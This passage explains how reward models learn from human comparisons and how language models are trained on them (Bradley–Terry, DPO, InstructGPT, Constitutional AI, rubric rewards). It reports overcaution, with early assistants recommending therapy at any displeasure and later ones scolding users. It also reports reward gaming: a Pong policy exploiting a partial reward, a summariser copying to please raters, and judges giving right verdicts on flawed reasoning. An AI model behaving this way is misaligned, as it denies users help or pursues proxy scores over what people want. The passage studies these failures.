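σ((r_A + c) − (r_B + c)) = σ(r_A − r_B).

The constant can differ from one request to the next, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out. Two replies about resetting a password might score 7 and 6, while the two about the kettle score −5 and −6. The model would fit the comparisons equally well if the pairs swapped scores. In practice one network scores every request, so the constants won't be completely arbitrary, but comparisons within a request don't correct them.

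Statisticians often fix the scores by convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), for example, makes the scores of all the items add up to zero. This gives every item a definite score, but the best item will usually have a positive score even if all the items are bad.

Comparisons alone therefore never show whether both outputs are bad. If two drafts both promise the refund and one has fewer spelling mistakes, raters will choose the tidier draft and the model will learn to score it higher. If the shop then blocks every reply that scores below some threshold, it has no reason to expect the threshold to separate replies that contradict the returns policy from those that don't. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) makes the same point about safety filters, arguing that they need an additional step to convert scores into calibrated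 probabilities. Even if that step is fitted to verdicts on single replies, one conversion formula for all requests can't correct for a constant in the scores that varies between requests.

### Fixing the zero

One remedy is to let raters reject both replies. Rho and Lee treat rejection as a third option whose score is always 0, and whose strength is therefore 1. With *R* for scores measured against this option,

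P(A) = exp(R_A) / (1 + exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)),

P(neither) = 1 / (1 + exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)).

The table applies these formulas to the kettle replies, first with the original scores and then with 3 subtracted from each.

| Scores, warm and dry | Warm preferred to dry | Rater picks warm | Rater picks dry | Rater rejects both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 0.731 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| −1 and −2 | 0.731 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.665 |

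A plain Bradley–Terry model makes the same prediction in both rows, but in the second row two thirds of raters find neither reply acceptable. A score above 0 now means that a rater shown only that reply would probably accept it. Rho and Lee point out that NVIDIA gave raters a similar option for HelpSteer2-Preference, an earlier dataset in the HelpSteer series, but used it only to clean the data by dropping those comparisons before training. DeepMind's Sparrow project also let raters flag all the replies as low quality.

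Rho and Lee tested their method in a simulation without human raters. A small language model wrote continuations of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier scored them from −1 to 1, with anything below 0 counting as unacceptable. Rho and Lee added random noise to these scores to simulate 10,000 choices, each of which picked one of two continuations or rejected both. On 1,000 new reviews, the reward model trained on these choices accepted 104 unacceptable continuations when given one per review. When it picked the best of 32 per review, it accepted 210, although average quality rose. A zero point doesn't prevent this, because choosing the highest of many imperfect scores favours continuations that the model overrates.

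Rho and Lee reduced the number to 63 by raising the threshold from 0 to about 0.6 when choosing the best of 16 continuations and 0.75 when choosing the best of 32. Average quality, on the classifier's scale, fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. They suggest that a customer-service system could pass a request to a person when no draft is good enough. The simulated raters' errors followed exactly the distribution the model assumes, so real raters might be harder to predict.

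Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare replies from two anonymous language models, has had a "both are bad" button since April 2023. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses these votes to set the zero point of its scores, by introducing an imaginary bad model whose score is always 0. The scores are for whole language models rather than single replies, and a network computes them from the request alone.

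However, the standard people apply in such votes can change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all fourteen pairs that had many votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent overall. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner showed no trend. People apparently became harder to satisfy but still agreed about which model was better.

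Harder requests could produce the same pattern. Chen and colleagues controlled for several measures of difficulty, but the data contained no text from the requests, so those measures may have missed some of the change. The same voters, identified by network address, also grew harsher over time. A shop that trained a filter on rejections from both years would mix two standards. The drift was similar across models, so votes on other unchanged models could serve as a reference. This correction reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

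Developers can also label individual replies. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that gives a probability to each grade on a fixed scale instead of a single score. To compare two replies, the model calculates the chance that a grade drawn at random from the first reply's probabilities is higher than one drawn from the second's. Some of the training replies are also labelled good, normal or bad, and training moves their probabilities towards the matching part of the scale. A bad reply should then get low grades even if it beat a worse one. Adding the labels changed the average score on four benchmarks by less than one point at each of four model sizes. This isn't surprising, since a benchmark that tests which of two replies is better doesn't measure whether the model can tell that both are bad.

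A third remedy is to subtract the score of a reference reply to the same request. *Poolwise* (2026) subtracts one offset per request in this way and confirms that this keeps the replies to each request in the same order. If a new draft about the kettle scores 0.5 more than a reference reply approved by the shop's staff, the model predicts that 62 per cent of raters would prefer the draft. But somebody has to supply a good reference for every request. Raters who don't know the returns policy may also still prefer the warm draft to the reference, and changing the zero point can't correct that mistake.

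### Learning from clips of robots and games

Raters in the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues could mark two video clips as a tie or say that they couldn't tell which was better. The system discarded the "can't tell" answers and recorded a tie as half a vote for each clip. In one task, where a simulated robot had to keep a pendulum upright, the instructions warned raters to expect many ties in which the pendulum had fallen in both clips. The system recorded these the same way as ties in which the pendulum was upright in both.

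The system ran three processes at once. In the first, a policy controlled a simulated robot or played an Atari game, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to increase the predicted reward. The second sent pairs of clips from the policy's recent behaviour to raters. The third fitted the reward model to the raters' answers. None of the processes waited for the others, so the reward model kept changing while the policy learned from it.

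Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and raters usually answered in three to five seconds. The reward model scored each moment of a clip, and the two clips' total scores went into the Bradley–Terry formula, so the model could learn which moments mattered even though raters judged only whole clips. The team also tried showing single moments from the robot tasks, but found that this would have required many more comparisons. Raters needed time to work out what was happening in very short clips, and longer clips gave them more context.

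The reward model was an ensemble, usually of three models, whose scores the system rescaled and averaged. Each model was trained on its own random sample of the comparisons. To choose what to show the rater, the system drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and kept those on which the models' predictions differed most. On some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random, even though a rater's answer should help most where the models disagree. The team called the method a crude approximation and suggested instead estimating how much each answer would improve the model.

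Christiano and colleagues mostly used tasks that already had a programmed reward, which they hid from the system and used to grade the trained policy. They also replaced the human raters with synthetic ones that always chose the clip with the higher programmed reward, which showed how much human error reduced the policy's performance.

On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human labels were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on the task with a four-legged robot called Ant. Human labels did better there, apparently because raters were told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the system did slightly better than with the true reward. The team suggested that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it also rewarded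 behaviour that usually comes before success.

Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human labels each, were more mixed. On most of the games, human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic ones, or slightly worse. In Qbert, the policy trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the policy trained on human labels did better than one trained with the same algorithm on the true reward. A policy that acts at random rarely earns the game's reward for overtaking another car, but raters gave it credit for getting closer. The results with human labels come from single training runs, and one of the researchers labelled two of the robot tasks, so small differences in results are weak evidence that human or synthetic labels are better.

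The researchers then used their own feedback to teach the system behaviours that had no programmed reward. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Another robot needed 800 comparisons to learn to run on one leg, and a car in Enduro needed about 1,300 to learn to stay level with other cars.

They also removed parts of the method one at a time, using synthetic labels. In one test, they collected all the labels at the start of training. In Pong, a simple table-tennis game, this sometimes produced a policy that had learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. It returned the ball in the same pattern over and over, and the rallies went on indefinitely. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward, and the policy scored very well on that part.

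Testing the reward model on more of the early clips might not have revealed the problem. Those clips came from an untrained policy that moved at random, so most of them probably showed it missing the ball or occasionally hitting it. A model that rewarded only returning the ball could have ranked such clips correctly. Its mistake began to matter once the policy could return the ball every time, and by then labelling had stopped. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback during training. Their full method collected labels throughout training, at a decreasing rate, and for Atari it used only the latest 3,000 labels.

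In another test, the team trained the model to predict the true total reward for each clip instead of comparisons. On the robot tasks, predicting comparisons worked much better, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari, where the team had reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither approach was consistently better. The team used comparisons mainly because people could give them consistently more easily than scores. Comparisons don't determine which behaviour should get zero reward, but this did little harm here because training the policy only required knowing which behaviour was better.

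### A score from a language model

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model that already follows instructions. They replace its final layer, which produces next-token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number, so the result is called a scalar reward model. The model reads a request and a reply, and its internal layers turn them into a long list of numbers, *h*. The new layer multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results, so the score is r = w · h. Training on comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss adjusts both these weights and the layers beneath them.

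One weakness of this design follows from the mathematics. After a rater prefers A to B, the loss pushes the weights in the direction

(1 − p) · (h_A − h_B),

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. The first factor is large when the model was wrong, as it should be. But the second is small when the two replies look alike to the network, even if one contains a fatal error. Suppose two drafts about the kettle differ only in the word "refund" or "replacement". The model may learn less from this comparison than from one between a polite reply and a rude one. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) found that pairs of replies to reasoning problems tend to be close together in this sense. Correcting for the distance raised accuracy on them by more than five per cent on average, according to *When Distance Distracts*.

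### Writing a critique before judging

A scalar score comes without an explanation, so a developer who sees a low one can't tell whether the facts or the tone lowered it. Generative reward models write a critique of two replies and then pick the better one. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if the choice matches the human label and 0 if it doesn't. But there are only two possible choices, so a model can easily make the right one even when its critique is poor.

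Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, used comments from HelpSteer3's raters to measure how often a correct verdict comes with a flawed critique. The critique was flawed for 26 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34 per cent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44 per cent of those from a reward model with 7 billion parameters. In one example, the reward model described two answers about the French Revolution as factually correct and preferred the better organised one. The human had chosen the same answer because the other contained historical errors.

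Gemini classified each critique as flawed or not by checking how well it matched the human one. On 49 critiques that the researchers had labelled by hand, the best version of this check that considered only the main points classified 45 correctly. It could still penalise a critique for a valid point that the human didn't mention, so the percentages are only approximate.

Their method, RM-NLHF, gives no reward for a wrong verdict, a reward of 1 for a right one, and a bonus when the critique behind a right verdict also matches the human's main points. Most datasets contain no human critiques, so a second model, MetaRM, learns to predict the bonus and supplies it for comparisons without one. As training changed how the reward model wrote, MetaRM became less accurate unless the team kept updating it on new critiques. Something similar happened in Pong, but here the system in training was itself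 a reward model.

The bonus improved the benchmark scores, but by less than the paper reports. For the model with 7 billion parameters, the seven scores average 63.4 per cent with the bonus and 61.6 per cent without it. The paper prints 64.8 for the first average, which doesn't match the scores it lists. Several scalar models of about the same size did better than either version, and generative models outperformed scalar ones only at larger sizes. In a separate test, the team trained a language model with each version of the reward model. Four AI judges preferred the replies from the language model trained with the bonus version 52 per cent of the time and those from the other 39 per cent, with the rest ties.

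Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, control the reward model's reasoning more tightly. The model first lists the differences between two replies and marks each as material or immaterial. It then turns the material differences into criteria, judges both replies on each criterion and picks a winner. In the kettle example, a model that had the returns policy would mark the promise of a refund as material and the warmth of the apology as immaterial.

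A larger language model wrote the examples from which RightDiff first learned this format. The larger model had to write the criteria before seeing the replies, so that it couldn't tailor them to favour one reply. The team kept only examples whose verdict agreed with the human label. In the reinforcement learning that followed, RightDiff received no reward for a wrong verdict, and its reward for a correct one depended on how many of the reference differences it had found. The scoring ignored differences beyond a set number. Without this limit, RightDiff listed about eight per comparison instead of three, which made it more likely to include the reference differences by chance.

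The table compares this reward with one given only for correct verdicts. The last column gives the percentage of cases in which the model reached the right verdict without the reference evidence.

| Training of the 8-billion-parameter model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Right verdict, wrong evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written examples only | 84.2 | 73.5 | 11.5 |
| Then rewarded for the verdict | 85.4 | 71.8 | 21.6 |
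| Then rewarded for verdict and evidence | 86.1 | 76.1 | 5.1 |

Rewarding the verdict alone raised accuracy on one benchmark but nearly doubled the share of verdicts that rested on the wrong evidence. It also lowered the score on RM-Bench, which includes replies whose length or formatting is misleading. The last column favours the full method, which trained the model to match reference evidence written by a language model. The full method's gain on RM-Bench is more convincing because that benchmark checks only the verdict.

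Critiques like these could help the shop more than a score, because they can identify the failure, such as a reply promising a refund after forty days. But RightDiff looks for differences between drafts, so if both promise the refund, the critique may never mention it. RM-NLHF has a related limitation. To score a single reply, the team had to run a tournament among several replies to the same request, and one reply wins even if all of them are bad.

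### Learning how strong a preference is

A choice between two replies records which one the rater preferred, but not by how much. A reward model trained on many comparisons can infer some of this from how often people choose each kind of reply, but most comparisons have only one verdict. If raters also state how strong their preference is, the loss can require a larger score gap for stronger preferences. *When Distance Distracts* found that such losses didn't consistently do better than plain Bradley–Terry.

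*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses only the order of the strengths, which it infers from signals such as response time. A quick answer often indicates a clear preference, but one person's quick answer may take as long as another's slow one. The method therefore groups comparisons whose signals should mean roughly the same thing, such as those made by one rater, and ranks each group from strongest to weakest. It adds an imaginary comparison with a gap of 0 at the bottom of each ranking.

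Suppose a rater chose quickly in one comparison and slowly in another, and the model gives the preferred replies leads of 2 and 1. ResponseRank calculates the probability of the observed ranking by choosing the top item first and then the next, each time in proportion to exp(gap):

exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1) + 1) × exp(1) / (exp(1) + 1) = 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486.

If the leads were reversed, with 1 for the quick choice and 2 for the slow one, the probability would be 0.245 × 0.881 = 0.216. Training therefore favours a larger lead for the quick choice. The Bradley–Terry loss would be the same in both cases, since it uses only the winner of each comparison. When a group contains a single comparison, the formula reduces to exp(gap) / (exp(gap) + 1), which is the Bradley–Terry probability.

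In simulations, ResponseRank matched Bradley–Terry using 61 to 83 per cent of the data. On MultiPref, a dataset of real comparisons in which four people judged each pair of replies, ranking comparisons by how far the raters agreed improved the score on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points. Ranking them by whether raters called their preference slight or clear improved it by only 0.6 points, which could have been chance. Ranking by response time didn't help, perhaps because the recorded time also included giving reasons and filling in other ratings.

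The Bradley–Terry baseline didn't use the agreement between raters, though it could have been trained on the share of raters who chose each reply. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra information and not from the ranking method. Measuring agreement is also expensive because it requires several raters per comparison. Kaufmann and colleagues didn't test whether their reward models produce better language models. In small experiments with simulated robots and driving, policies generally improved, but the differences were often within the margin of error.

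The paper argues for learning the strength of preferences partly because it would help a system decide when a risky action is worth taking. But knowing the strength of preferences wouldn't give the scores a zero point. Even a complete and accurate ranking of the gaps between replies determines the scores only up to a change of scale and an added constant, so one reply can score far above another when both are unacceptable.

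## How language models are trained on human preferences

Developers change what a language model writes by training it to produce replies that a reward model scores highly, but training on the score alone can ruin the text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to continue passages from books in a positive tone. When the only reward was the score from a program that recognises positive reviews, GPT-2 wrote phrases like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

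### Reward minus a penalty for change

Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the starting model. Training aims to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where *x* is a request, *y* is a reply drawn from the policy π, *r* is the reward model's score and π₀ is the starting model. The number β sets the price of change.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. Researchers can estimate it by sampling many replies from the policy, dividing each reply's probability under the policy by its probability under the starting model, and averaging the natural logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is 0 when the two models give every reply the same probability, and positive otherwise.

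The penalty keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained to score, and discourages the policy from giving the same high-scoring reply every time. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiment with book passages, raters judged only the tone, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

This problem has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies each reply's starting probability by exp(r/β), then divides by a constant so that the probabilities add up to 1:

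π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Suppose the shop's assistant gives the warm reply about the cracked kettle half the time and the dry reply the other half. The reward model scores the warm reply 2 and the dry reply 1, and β is 0.5. The new weights are 0.5 × e⁴ = 27.3 and 0.5 × e² = 3.7, so the warm reply's probability rises from 50 to 88.1 per cent. The table compares this policy with two alternatives.

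| Probability of the warm reply | Average reward | KL divergence | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.500 | 0 | 1.500 |
| 88.1% | 1.881 | 0.328 | 1.717 |
| 100% | 2.000 | 0.693 | 1.653 |

Adding a constant to both scores wouldn't change the policy, so it doesn't matter here that comparisons don't fix the scores' zero point. But the policy can favour a reply more strongly than the raters do. The reward model predicts that 73.1 per cent of raters prefer the warm reply, and the policy now gives that reply 88.1 per cent of the time, even though the reply makes a false promise. The two figures would match if β were 1, and lowering β would widen the gap.

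The result also depends on the starting model. If the higher-scoring reply had started with a probability of 1 per cent, the same training would have raised it only to about 7 per cent.

### One step of training

A real assistant can write far too many replies for anyone to add up *Z*, so developers approach the solution in small steps. In InstructGPT's training, the policy received a random customer request and wrote one reply, and the reward model scored it. The penalised reward for that reply is

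R = r(x, y) − β ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)).

Its average over the policy's replies is exactly the quantity to maximise. A policy-gradient step then changes the model's parameters in the direction

(R − b) · ∇ ln π(y | x).

The second factor is the direction that makes the reply more probable. The baseline *b* is roughly the reward the policy usually receives on this request. Training makes a reply more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below.

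In a simple case, the shop's assistant has two parameters, one for each kettle reply, and chooses each reply with probability proportional to the exponential of its parameter. Both parameters start at 0, and the baseline is 1.5. If the assistant draws the warm reply, it receives a reward of 2, which is 0.5 above the baseline. The gradient of the warm reply's log-probability is +0.5 for its own parameter and −0.5 for the other. Multiplying this gradient by the 0.5 difference and taking a step of size 1 moves the parameters to 0.25 and −0.25, which raises the warm reply's probability from 50 to 62.2 per cent. Drawing the dry reply would have had the same effect, because its reward is 0.5 below the baseline and the step would lower its probability.

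As the warm reply becomes more common, its penalty grows. When it is given 88.1 per cent of the time, both replies score 1.717 after the penalty, so no further shift would raise the average.

Real models use the same billions of parameters for all requests, so a training step that makes one refund promise more likely may also affect replies about parcels. The reward also applies to the whole reply, so if the warm reply scores well for its apology, the step reinforces both the apology and the false promise.

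A single sampled reply gives a noisy estimate of how to change the policy. Ouyang and colleagues therefore used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that works on batches of replies and limits how much each batch can change the policy. In PPO, a second network estimates the baseline, which is the expected reward against which each reply's reward is compared. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a newer method, replaces this network's estimate with the average reward of several replies to the same request.

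### Skipping the separate reward model

PPO needs several large models in memory and fresh replies throughout training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to avoid both by rearranging the exact solution to give the reward:

r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β ln Z(x).

The last term can't be calculated, but it is the same for every reply to a request. It therefore cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reply's score from another's:

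P(A over B) = σ(β ln(π(A) / π₀(A)) − β ln(π(B) / π₀(B))).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the policy's own probabilities to predict the rater's choice, and trains the policy on the comparisons with the same cross-entropy loss that a reward model would use. In the kettle example, a policy whose probability of giving the warm reply has risen from 50 to 88.1 per cent gives that reply a score of 0.283 and the dry one −0.717. The gap is 1, so the predicted preference for the warm reply is 73.1 per cent, as before.

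Each update raises the probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the rejected reply. The change is larger when the policy's implied scores favour the rejected reply more strongly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

DPO's implied score for a reply is zero if the reply is as probable as it was in the starting model, and positive if it has become more probable. A positive score doesn't mean that the reply is good. If the assistant could write only bad replies to some request, training would still make the least bad of them more likely and so give it a positive score.

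Rafailov and colleagues tested models of up to 6 billion parameters. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's output above human-written summaries about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for PPO. People comparing the two methods directly chose DPO's summary 58 per cent of the time. The evidence is weaker for dialogue, because the only PPO model the team tested was one that others had trained, and it did no better than the base model at any setting they tried. They instead compared DPO with picking the best of 128 replies by a reward model's score, and DPO did about as well or better.

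*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits DPO with simpler code and steadier training. But basic DPO learns only from a fixed set of comparisons. If the policy starts making a mistake that isn't in those comparisons, no rater or reward model evaluates it during training.

### The summariser that copied

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues ran an early test of training language models on human preferences. They used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, and raters chose the best of four outputs. About 5,000 choices were enough to train the model to continue book passages in a positive or vividly descriptive style. Raters preferred the trained model's positive continuations to the original model's 88 per cent of the time, and its descriptive ones 86 per cent of the time.

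Training a model to summarise took 60,000 human choices and had a different result. The model mostly copied, taking whole sentences from the source 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent of the time for news articles. But it was selective about what it copied. Its summaries began with the source's first three words for 28 per cent of all Reddit posts, but for only 0.2 per cent of those that opened with a word like "hi" or "so".

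Raters preferred these summaries to human-written ones for 96 per cent of the Reddit posts and 84 per cent of the news articles. But they liked these summaries less than ones a program made by copying the first three sentences of the post or article.

Ziegler and colleagues gave two explanations for why raters preferred copying. The first is that the instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and copied sentences are usually true. When the researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from each model, 26 and 29 of the copying model's were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained on human-written summaries. The second is that raters may have looked for copying because it is a quick way to confirm that a summary is accurate. This better explains why they rated the human summaries poorly, and it would mean that the model learned the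 raters' shortcut.

In another run, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward, while the penalty still kept the text natural. Raters were told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote only that kind of text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only after training had finished. The ratings were sound, and the result was worse because the reward model had learned them well.

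### InstructGPT

OpenAI applied the method to general instructions in 2022. Ouyang and colleagues first trained GPT-3 on example replies that raters had written to about 13,000 requests. They then fitted a reward model with 6 billion parameters to raters' rankings of replies, and ran PPO on 31,000 customer requests that needed no human labels. Before running PPO, they shifted the reward model's scores by a constant so that the raters' example replies had an average score of 0.

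Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to GPT-3 of the same size 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. They even preferred the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the largest GPT-3. These results reflect both training on example replies and reinforcement learning from rankings. Raters preferred InstructGPT to a model trained only on the example replies about 73 per cent of the time, so reinforcement learning from the rankings added a good deal.

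On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. It produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but did no better on two tests of social bias.

Reinforcement learning also lowered scores on some older benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing in updates that raised the probability of text from GPT-3's training data. Raters liked the resulting model as much as the one trained without these updates.

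### Helpful against harmless

Anthropic trained its 2022 assistant, which had up to 52 billion parameters, with reinforcement learning without first training it on human-written replies. Bai and colleagues set β, the weight on the KL penalty, at only 0.001. The KL divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty usually reduced the reward by less than 0.1, and they thought it might be unnecessary. With β this small, the policy that exactly maximizes the reward minus the penalty would almost always give the top-scoring reply. Presumably the limited length of training, more than the penalty, kept the trained policy from reaching that solution.

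Bai and colleagues also noticed that for much of training the reward rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The kettle example shows the same pattern. Raising the probability of the warm reply from 50 to 55 per cent gives a divergence of 0.005, and raising it to 60 per cent gives 0.020, which is four times the divergence for twice the gain. They suggested using this pattern to predict roughly how far a policy must move to reach a given reward, though it predicts only the reward model's score and not what the replies will be like.

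The team tested whether collecting comparisons from newly trained versions of the model helped for reasons other than the extra data. They trained two assistants on equal amounts of data, one using only comparisons of the starting model's replies and the other using an even mixture of all three batches. Raters clearly preferred the second assistant.

Helpfulness and harmlessness proved hard to combine. A reward model trained only on helpfulness data did much worse than chance at picking the harmless reply, and vice versa. Training on both kinds of data solved this for the reward model, but not entirely for the policy. Some early versions of the policy recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

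Bai and colleagues traced this to the ratings. A model can score very well on harmful requests by refusing, which is much easier to learn than being helpful. Raters had also been picking the *more* harmful reply, so the data showed what to avoid but rarely what an excellent answer looked like, such as one explaining why the request was harmful. The policy's harmlessness scores reached the top of the range in the comparison data while its helpfulness scores were still ordinary. Training on a larger share of helpfulness requests partly fixed the problem.

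### AI judgements of harm

Later that year Anthropic replaced all the human labels for harmlessness. In the Constitutional AI project, Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles, such as choosing the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would give. They then trained the model in two stages.

In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answered requests designed to provoke harmful replies. It then criticised and rewrote each answer four times, using a randomly chosen principle each time. The researchers trained a new model on the rewritten answers. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful, and large models did almost as well without writing a criticism first.

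In the second stage, the new model wrote pairs of replies, and another language model answered a multiple-choice question about which reply better fitted a principle. This gave 182,831 harmlessness comparisons. The team trained a reward model on these and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, then ran reinforcement learning as before.

AI judges have one technical advantage over a single rater, since they can give a probability instead of just a choice. With a target of 60 per cent, the loss is lowest when the two replies' scores differ by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, whereas one rater's vote always pushes the gap wider. The team found that probabilities worked much better than yes-or-no labels. When the judge reasoned in writing first, its probabilities were almost always close to 0 or 100 per cent and the trained assistant's replies became more extreme, but limiting the probabilities to between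 40 and 60 per cent helped.

Raters found the resulting assistant less harmful than equally helpful ones trained on human labels, and it hardly ever gave evasive answers. But the comparison favoured it, because these raters were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, while the older harmlessness labels had probably rewarded evasion. New human labels might have narrowed the gap.

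With too much training, the assistant scolded users or added stock phrases, such as telling people who asked about racism that they were valued. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, and doing so is much quicker than collecting new labels. A short list of principles is also easier to inspect than tens of thousands of labels. Someone still has to choose the principles, and the researchers admitted that their own choice had been fairly ad hoc.

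### Human preferences in 2025 and 2026

Developers now combine several kinds of reward. Programs check answers in mathematics and code. For tasks that no program can check, language models increasingly judge replies against a rubric, a written list of criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds such criteria in the technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, all from Chinese developers, but notes that reports like these often document the criteria only in part.

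DeepSeek went furthest in replacing the 2022 method. According to its report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company trained specialist models with GRPO and stopped using scalar reward models because they need so many human labels. Rules and test cases score the tasks that are easy to check. For the rest, the model being trained also acts as a generative reward model, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its writing. DeepSeek still used a small, varied set of human annotations. The risk is that a model judging its own work will miss its own errors. If it has learned the returns policy incorrectly, it may write the false refund promise and then approve it.

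Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) used no human preference labels in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*. GPT-5 wrote a rubric for each request before training, and a smaller model marked each criterion as met, partly met or not met. The reward averaged the weighted rubric score with an overall mark. If a request set exact limits, such as a word count, the average also included the result of a program that checked them.

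A rubric for the kettle request might give a weight of 3 to following the returns policy, 2 to explaining what happens next and 1 to apologising. If both replies explain the next step, the dry one scores 5/6 and the warm one 3/6. The rubric scores each reply separately and shows which criteria it failed. With equal weights, both replies would score 2/3, so the comparison depends heavily on who sets the weights.

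Training on 13,000 requests raised the average score over five benchmarks from 60.7 to 65.4 for Qwen3-30B-A3B and from 63.9 to 71.9 for GLM-4.7-Flash. The best version scored 85.1 on RewardBench 2 when judging finished replies, compared with 84.1 for a strong conventional reward model, though it did slightly worse on RM-Bench. Weng and colleagues show that new preference labels aren't always necessary. Human preferences may still have influenced the results indirectly, through the earlier training of the models that wrote and applied the rubrics.

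Anthropic still collects human preferences. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the later stages of training aim to produce behaviour that matches the values in Claude's constitution. The card also lists "preference selection" among the tasks of paid workers, alongside safety evaluation and attempts to provoke bad behaviour. It doesn't give the share of training that relies on these workers' choices, so outsiders can't tell how much of the model's behaviour those choices could explain.

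A model can also learn from human preferences how to write the rubrics. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes one that writes criteria for judging long research reports. A research assistant trained with rewards based on its rubrics did better on every measured dimension than assistants trained with GPT-5's rubrics or with general ones written by people.

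## How accurate reward models are, before and after optimisation

Every method of training on human preferences relies on predictions about replies that nobody has rated. Developers usually test a reward model by holding some comparisons back from its training and counting how often it gives the higher score to the reply the rater chose. A reward model can do well on this test and still produce a bad policy, because training the policy favours the replies with the highest scores, and some of those scores are high by mistake.

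### Predicting choices on new comparisons

A reward model often agrees with a single rater on about 70 per cent of comparisons like those it was trained on, as InstructGPT's did. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) trained ten language models on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless comparisons, and all of them had an AUC below 0.74. Adding four measurements of each reply (its length, whether it was a refusal, a toxicity score and its similarity in meaning to the request) raised the best model's AUC to 0.84. Disagreement between raters limits any predictor, but some of the original errors probably came from the models themselves, because length and refusals were already visible in the text they were given.

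Accuracy doesn't show whether a model's probabilities are right. Suppose a reward model scores warm replies 3 points above dry ones. It then predicts that 95 per cent of raters will choose the warm reply, but only 73 per cent do. Dividing every score by 3 corrects the probability without changing any ranking, so accuracy stays the same. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) made a similar correction because its simulated rater always chose the better reply, however small the difference, so the reward models could not learn which choices were close.

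Anthropic's 2022 reward models needed little correction for over- or underconfidence. Bai and colleagues found that models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were well calibrated on held-out data, and that those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident. But dividing all of a model's scores by the same number can't correct it if it is overconfident on some topics, such as refunds, and underconfident on others, such as parcels.

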